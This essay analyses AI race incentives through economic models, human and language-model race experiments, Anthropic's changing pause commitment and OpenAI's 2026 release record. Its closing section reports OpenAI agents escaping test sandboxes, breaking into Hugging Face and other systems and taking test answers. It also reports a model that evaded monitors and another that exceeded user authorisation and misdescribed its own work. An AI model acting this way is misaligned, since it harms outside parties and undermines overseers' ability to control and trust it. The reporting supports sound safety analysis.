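Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, unlike in the two-firm game at a risk of 10 percent, where both would have been better off if both had tested. Better monitoring or more trust wouldn't slow firms below the cutoff, because they don't want to slow down. Yet a hazard of 0.04 a year, just below the cutoff in the example, adds up to a 33 percent chance of disaster over ten years.

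The public might well object to that. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' profits, so harm to outsiders does not affect either cutoff. They note that firms would pace more readily if they took some of the wider losses into account.

Pacing is also not always the most profitable way to cooperate. If the discount rate and the hazard add up to less than α, two firms between the cutoffs can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The example meets this condition, with a discount rate of 0.15 and a hazard of 0.10. Firms that cooperate successfully may therefore still choose to run some risk of disaster.

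If β rises from 0.2 to 0.28, so that each firm's progress harms the other more, the lower cutoff surprisingly falls from 0.05 to 0.01. Firms that gain mostly at each other's expense gain little when both race, so a small hazard is enough to make pacing better for both. But the upper cutoff stays at 0.15, so racing remains stable too, and the outcome depends more on whether the firms trust each other.

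Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, as do a higher hazard and more patient firms. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.01 and 0.03. However, this assumes the hazard jumps to its full level as soon as the firms cross the threshold. If it instead starts at zero and grows with distance past the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, and racing can remain stable even when safety moves almost as fast as the firms.

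It also matters how early the firms start. Under the pacing strategy, two evenly matched firms that are far above the threshold keep racing, because they would otherwise have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, giving up growth while the danger continued.

Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. In Gan's model, a pledge by all developers to slow down would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. Restraint can last in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can punish a rival that breaks its word, whereas Gan's developers choose their research shares once and cannot respond. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly a developer would notice a broken promise.

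### When rivals cannot see each other's models

Developers can work with a new model internally before anyone outside knows what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and releasing it. Until release, the model is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger.

A firm that secretly abandons a pacing agreement can develop at full speed for a lag of L before its rival finds out, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can then start racing too, but it never closes the gap because both firms have the same maximum speed. A firm therefore gains more by cheating when the lag is longer.

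Pacing is unstable when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, however short the lag, and can survive any lag when the hazard is above the upper cutoff. In between, it survives only if the lag is short enough, again provided that the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. With the numbers used above and a constant hazard, the longest lag that pacing can survive is about six months if the hazard is 0.055, one year if it is 0.06, and almost six years if it is 0.10. A few months of secrecy would therefore make an agreement unstable only if the hazard were barely high enough to support one.

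Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outsiders follow their internal work, and mention METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. Their formal model probably understates the value of such access because it treats an unreleased AI system as harmless. In practice, the system could be stolen, or could cause damage while the developer's own staff were using it.

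Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, looks more closely at monitoring and trust. In its model, a firm that stops can never start again, and the danger comes only from new development. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

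They then allow each firm to suspect that its rival is the type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

When trust is moderate, a modest improvement in detection speed could make a race worse. Each firm would like to stop second, after making sure that its rival has stopped. Faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for confirmation, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

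Both papers concentrate on two firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, the argument for stopping extends to more firms if they all see each other's decisions immediately. Fudenberg and Koh have no such result for pacing. Pacing seems harder to sustain among five developers than between two, because one developer that never slows down can keep pushing the frontier above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that everyone knows where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross it. In the two-firm game, a disagreement about the danger was enough to make a worried firm skip its tests.

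### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and 340 completed the experiment.

The participants played in anonymous pairs, each taking the role of a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. Players also earned a small amount each round.

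| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine. The player who had moved further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

The winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

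For players who never change course, this race has the same three ranges of risk as the two-firm game. Two players who always choose safe get 59 each on average, which is half the prize plus 1 for each of nine rounds. If the maximum risk is m, a player who always chooses unsafe gets 121.6(1 − m) against a safe rival and 68(1 − m) against an unsafe one. A player who always chooses safe gets 5.4 against an unsafe rival. Therefore, only unsafe play is stable when m is below 51.5 percent, either choice is stable between 51.5 and 92.1 percent, and only safe play is stable above 92.1 percent.

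The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent was therefore in the lowest range, and the other two groups were in the middle range. But real players could change course, which makes always playing safe a poor strategy. A rival could choose unsafe once, play safe from then on, and win by half a step at very little risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe 56 percent of the time. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. After seeing the early results, they added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, and its players chose unsafe more often, 64 percent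 of the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns and found that the strongest predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen unsafe, the odds that the player would do the same roughly doubled.

They also found that players who had fallen behind chose unsafe more often than players who were ahead. This is the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for it is thin. It applies when both players chose safe in the previous round, and it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048, where the usual limit is 0.05). It is not significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect of being behind changes direction. Nobody had predicted the pattern, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

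A more basic problem is that Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but gave every participant a rival, so they cannot say how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. People playing alone might also have taken risks for better pay. The paper's advice to reduce competitive pressure may be right, but it goes beyond what the experiment tested.

The danger also differed from the one in the models, because a setback hit only the player who had taken the risks and won. A player could avoid it entirely by staying behind, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a disaster also ruins the firm that is behind.

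### Language models playing the same race

In August 2026, a larger group that included both experimenters repeated the race with language models as players (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under the same three levels of risk and compared the models' first five rounds with those of the human participants.

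| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Most of the models played in a narrow range of ways, while people varied widely. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and the human players showed all eleven. Claude Opus 5 used only two, both of which began with a safe choice by each player. GPT-5.4-nano was less predictable. Its average was close to the human one, but about half of its races fitted none of the eleven patterns.

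The models also differed in what they responded to. The rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of an unsafe choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. The distance between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Gemini-3-Flash chose unsafe 100 percent of the time at the lowest risk and 54 percent of the time at the highest. People barely distinguished between the two higher risk levels.

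Pham and colleagues gave some models one of six descriptions of the executive they represented, ranging from cautious to fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the least raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using the two OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of competition.

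In these larger races, GPT-5-nano seemed to share the human tendency to take risks when behind. Without a description of the executive, it chose unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. With a risk-loving description, it chose unsafe more often when leading than when last. That may be because choosing unsafe speeds a player up, so a player who does it often tends to be in the lead. The human data have the same problem, since a player's position partly depends on earlier choices.

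The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with a smaller model outside the main seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time. Its share of unsafe choices ranged from 0 to about 33 percent depending on the story used to present the same rules. Researchers who try out safety policies on language models first, as a cheap substitute for people, could easily end up measuring the effect of how they worded their instructions instead of the effect of the policies.

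### From a game to a company

A stylised game can show that certain incentives are enough to produce certain behaviour. The participants had no grudge against their rivals, they knew the exact risk, and their attitudes to risk did not explain their choices. Many still chose unsafe development when they could lose nearly everything they had won. Explaining a race between AI companies therefore does not require assuming that their leaders are unusually reckless.

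But we can infer very little about companies from the size of these effects. The participants played for a few pounds over about nine rounds and could not talk to each other, sign an agreement or build a reputation. AI developers can do all three, and they also answer to boards, investors, customers and courts. A game in which players could make promises and inspect each other's progress would be a better test of Fudenberg and Koh's argument.

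Companies could be less careful than the players, who always knew which choice was unsafe and risked only their own earnings. A developer can persuade itself that a shorter round of tests is good enough, and it can endanger outsiders.

The games suggest what to look for in how real developers behave. If companies behave as the players did, a developer will loosen its safeguards soon after a rival does, even when its view of the danger has not changed. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, developers that are close together and believe the danger is high can hold back as long as each can see the other doing the same.

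## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's promise to pause is a good test of whether a real developer loosens its safeguards when it expects its rivals to be careless, because the company wrote the promise down, revised it several times and published its reasons.

According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements over OpenAI's direction and approach to safety. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework for frontier models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an appraisal for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

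### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stricter security and stronger protection against misuse. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

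Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could provide the required safeguards. It would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it quadrupled, and every three months. If the tests gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, training would stop while staff worked out how dangerous the model was. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior staff would consider deleting them.

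A pause would be expensive, and Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one. Customers would keep access to older models during the pause.

Anthropic also said it would measure the danger of its models against a world without other companies' language models. It explained in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from its own models would not be acceptable just because rivals' models posed the same risk.

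The main text did make one exception, for an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help to stop it. The exception would not have covered an ordinary competitor that skimped on testing.

Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the promise to pause. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company's public mission.

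### How the exception grew

| Version | When Anthropic could relax its safeguards | What it would do in return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help to stop it | Consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as possible |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Another developer has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
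| 3.0, February 2026 | No exception needed, because the strongest safeguards are now recommendations to the whole industry | Publish regular reports on the risks of its models |

The exception in the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* appeared in a footnote and covered ordinary competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already created the danger, Anthropic's own models would add little to it. This argument is based on marginal risk, the extra risk that one company's decision creates given what everyone else is doing.

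Suppose a rival's model has no safeguards and gives terrorists a 5 percent chance of a successful attack in a given year. A second model without safeguards might raise that to only 5.5 percent, because most attackers need only one model. The second developer can truthfully argue that dropping its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Once it has done so, the rival can argue that restoring its own safeguards would remove only half a point. Both are right about their own effect, but together they leave a risk they could have prevented. The 2023 footnote had guarded against this reasoning.

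In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the wider exception in footnote 17. Its opening lines still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which made the promise sound much firmer than it was with the footnote included.

The same version narrowed the level 3 security standard, which Anthropic was about to apply for the first time. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with authorised access to the weights. Anthropic did not mention competitors in its explanation, saying instead that theft by a few employees would hardly change the risks that level 3 was meant to address.

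### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the general promise to pause. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the highest thresholds, the earlier policy had required security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. The new version makes this a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

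Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

In Gan's model, restraint by one developer lowers the risk, which gives some reason to doubt that a lone pause would backfire. But the developers in the model are all equally careful, while Anthropic's argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Anthropic may be more careful, but any developer would like to believe that about itself, and outsiders can't easily check it.

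Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, denies in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that today's situation is a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. Such rivals resemble the firms below the lower cutoff in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which prefer racing over mutual restraint. If Karnofsky is right, only outside force or a change in how those companies see the danger would slow them.

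Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version: the US government had turned away from safety rules and towards competitiveness, and one company might be unable to build the highest safeguards. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that nobody can currently protect a model against the most capable state attackers and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

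Providing the safeguards is difficult, but that alone does not explain why Anthropic had to drop its promise, which was to pause if it could not provide them in time. A developer with no rivals could wait for the safeguards, losing revenue but not its position. Being unable to provide them is a reason to drop the promise only if waiting would harm the developer too much, and rivals account for much of that harm.

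### A penalty for honest measurement

Anthropic's other main reason concerns its own judgement. The old policy required the company to pause or drastically slow development if it declared that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds without the safeguards in place. Those thresholds covered models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required safeguards by then without stopping development, perhaps for years.

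A declaration would therefore have seriously harmed Anthropic, and the people deciding whether to make it worked there. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

This pressure matters more when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available.

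Research ability is no easier to measure. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing that threshold would have required a written argument that the risks were acceptable, not a pause. But a company that struggles to tell whether a model can replace a junior researcher will also struggle to tell whether it has crossed the higher thresholds.

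Removing the penalty makes honest assessment easier. Letting outsiders decide when a model has passed a threshold would also help, but Anthropic has only partly done this. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, requires the company to seek an external review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Anthropic still decides whether a model is highly capable.

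The definition of a highly capable model is demanding. Either the model could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress must double in speed, probably because of automated research. In July Anthropic chose the narrower reading of the second test. If AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level, the threshold has not been passed. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define.

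### Three commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic removed some, but not all, of its commitments to delay. An appendix to its current policy describes three situations in which the company's conduct would depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic would need to know | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
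| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

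Anthropic would have to know about its competitors' unreleased models to know that it was in the lead. Anyone can test a public model, but a rival may already be using a much stronger one internally. Anthropic could perhaps rule this out if it were a year or more ahead and its rivals lacked the chips to catch up. If a rival were a few months behind, clear evidence would be very hard to get without inspectors or a leak.

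Even then, the commitment lasts only as long as the lead. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed a year to finish its safeguards, it would delay for about four months and then be free to continue with them unfinished. The delay would still be a sacrifice, because Anthropic would have given up a lead it could have extended.

In the case of careful competitors, Anthropic needs evidence about all of them. If it were 90 percent sure that each of five competitors was careful, and these judgements were independent, it would be only 59 percent sure that all five were. One secretive developer anywhere could keep the commitment from ever applying. Anthropic could obtain the evidence if every developer published detailed risk reports and let independent experts check them. Getting every developer to do so would probably take a law or a binding agreement, which might well require the safeguards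 directly.

General upleveling is the only one of the three that could easily apply today, since it does not require a highly capable model and a single competitor's published work could be enough. Some companies have already adopted filters against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's, so safeguards do spread this way. Anthropic would have to estimate what the safeguard cost its competitor, but engineers can often make a reasonable guess. The commitment is weak, however, because it does not include a promise to delay. Anthropic has made that promise only for situations in which it will rarely have the evidence it needs.

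Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgement. Karnofsky expects these commitments, as written, to do little good or harm, and sees them mainly as a way to signal intentions.

None of the three covers the situation that Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite, in which a careless rival is level with it. In that situation, Anthropic may continue or pause. If it justifies continuing partly by the risk from other companies' models, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and describe its efforts to bring about regulation, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the current policy adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

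In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item based on Financial Times reporting, reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If that part is the threshold for automated research, the commitments about a lead and careful competitors are no longer hypothetical.

### OpenAI's version of the exception

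OpenAI gave itself a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

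OpenAI's exception was narrower than Anthropic's of October 2024 in two ways. OpenAI could relax its safeguards only after a rival had released a model, while Anthropic could act when a rival was on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI also had to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, while Anthropic had set no lower limit. OpenAI's limit was not very reassuring, though, because it depended on how weak the rival's safeguards were. If safeguards could be scored out of ten and a rival released a model with a score of two, OpenAI could drop from eight to three and still keep its word.

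Anthropic adopted its wider exception six months before OpenAI adopted its own, so it was not copying OpenAI. The two companies may have influenced each other, or each may have concluded separately that an unconditional promise was too dangerous to make. OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025, and later revisions may have changed it.

### Did competition break the promise?

Anthropic cited competition in writing when it made the decision. By its own account, it was acting on a prediction about its rivals, much like the worried firm in the two-firm game. This is consistent with the testimony of Jacob Coxon, who did research at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety. The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* also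 quotes Anthropic's recent statement that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

But the change also had causes other than competition. Karnofsky had pushed for it since February 2025 and describes it mainly as a way to correct design flaws. Even a company with no competitors would have had trouble with unclear thresholds. It would also lose money during a pause and be tempted to conclude that its models were safe.

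One defence of Anthropic is that its promise was always conditional and the new version only made the conditions plain. This is fair for the policy from October 2024 onwards, but much less convincing for 2023, when the exception required something close to a world emergency and Anthropic had explicitly refused to excuse itself by pointing to other companies. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily have believed Anthropic had committed to pause even if other companies did not, and he holds the company responsible for that impression.

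The conditions also changed. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. So when nobody knows what competitors are doing, Anthropic may keep the weaker safeguards, whereas the old rule would have required the stronger ones. Since Anthropic expects to have little evidence, the starting point could matter more than the exceptions.

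Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They describe three options for Anthropic: keep its promise and pause, keep the promise and then use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, because they already thought a pause unlikely and would rather have an honest policy than one the company would not follow. They also value the new risk reports, which cover models Anthropic uses internally as well as those it sells.

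Anthropic weakened a promise about future models but did not lower any safeguard already in place. It still commits, whatever its competitors do, to the level 3 protections, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The change is therefore good evidence that a voluntary promise can be weakened before it is tested, but it is not an example of a company removing a working safeguard to catch up with a rival.

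Anthropic had other choices besides those three. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Anthropic could also have promised a fixed-length delay, which would have set the company back less than an open-ended pause. Karnofsky considered writing the new policy and holding it back until the company needed the old exception, and concedes that this would not obviously have been wrong. A company can also pause without dropping out of the race. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson on the company's recent pause in training its most advanced models. OpenAI cancelled a planned release at about the same time.

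Other critics were much harsher. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, undercutting its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its interests. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 prominent signers, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl. According to Mint, the Center also objected to Anthropic dropping its pause commitment and alleged that the company had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

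The signers included both people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down. The statement is therefore hard to dismiss as the work of one faction, but many signers may not have wanted a pause. Anthropic's filing for its share sale is more telling evidence. Mint reports that the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. Automated AI research would also trigger the strictest part of Anthropic's policy, so the company has a financial reason to pursue the ability it regards as most dangerous.

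Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. In September, a spokesperson had answered questions about the company's motives by pointing out that it had called for regulation for several years. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed principles for a law. These calls for regulation are consistent with the claim that no company can safely stop alone, but they do not address the complaint that Anthropic withdrew its promise before the situation it feared had arisen.

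Anthropic has kept at least some of the goals that replaced the promise. It launched its planned research projects on extreme security by April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it also finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters in October, almost three months early. Anthropic sets and grades these goals itself, and neither of these two required it to hold back a model. Karnofsky hopes that companies will do more and more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down", which governments could then make compulsory. Precautions that delay a release would probably become law last by that route, because no company would already be taking them.

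## OpenAI's release decisions, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's record is a more direct test than Anthropic's weakening of a promise about models it had not yet built, because OpenAI's decisions concerned models it was about to sell. In 2024 and 2025, people familiar with OpenAI's safety tests complained that the company rushed the tests to meet launch dates. In 2026, OpenAI paused training runs, delayed one model and cancelled another.

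### Tests measured in days

OpenAI's staff had about a week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before its launch in May 2024, the Washington Post reported that July. Managers had already chosen the date and invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the schedule was tight but the tests were sufficient. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

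In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for tests that used to take months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work quicker. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

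Automation can shorten testing without making it worse, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But automated tests mostly find the problems their designers thought to look for. One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a one-week test would probably have missed them.

The shorter tests fit the claim about competition. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when it had few serious rivals and ChatGPT had not yet turned chatbots into a business. By the spring of 2025 it had several serious rivals, and within days of the Financial Times report it revised its safety framework to take account of careless ones. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision had drawn criticism. OpenAI was also releasing far more models by then and could hardly have tested each for six months, although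 its rivals were one reason it released so many.

In December 2025, competition from Google clearly influenced when OpenAI launched GPT-5.2. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* describes an urgent push to speed up development after Google released Gemini 3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, paused less important projects and moved their teams to the main models. The episode is better evidence about speed than about safety, because a company can hurry a launch this way without shortening its safety tests.

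### From July to November 2026

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Disclosed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test |
| 7 August | Paused some work on Astra, an unreleased model, because of its hacking ability |
| 18 August | Announced that it had slowed development |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had put on hold |
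| 1 September | Rated Astra "Critical" for hacking ability |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 25 September | Disclosed that an agent had escaped five days earlier |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download, discovered an intruder in its systems that turned out to be an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with their usual refusals reduced, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out, broke into Hugging Face and took the answers to the test. They also got into four accounts on other services.

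OpenAI found more cases of external harm as it searched its records. Engadget's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists an Australian public health system and a German coding forum among the places its agents had entered, and says they had also targeted two US federal agencies' websites. Agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to photo-sharing sites more than 50 times. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026), OpenAI later apologised for its handling of the Australian case and conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

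Early in August, OpenAI found that Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, was much better at hacking than earlier models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is rated "Critical", the top level, if it can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a goal. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, so it paused any work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model because of concerns about hacking.

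OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a slowdown that went further. For two weeks OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success, on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. TechSpot noted that OpenAI never said when the slowdown had begun. If the restarted run was the one on hold, the hold lasted at least ten days and possibly several weeks.

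OpenAI also introduced monitoring that checks its models' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. The company estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not intend to pass this cost directly to customers.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. But it was also better at controlling what it revealed in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6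 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The institute published this finding more than three weeks after the release.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. Under the procedure it had announced in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI then halted training and tests of its most powerful models for a second time, along with other uses involving software tools.

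### What GPT-6.1 Astra failed on

Eight days after that escape, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision before OpenAI confirmed it.

The model had two main faults. It went beyond what users had authorised, sometimes by carrying on without asking permission or by using outside tools when that was unsafe. It also described what it had and hadn't done less accurately than its predecessor did. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it was nevertheless better at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before a task was finished, which OpenAI calls laziness.

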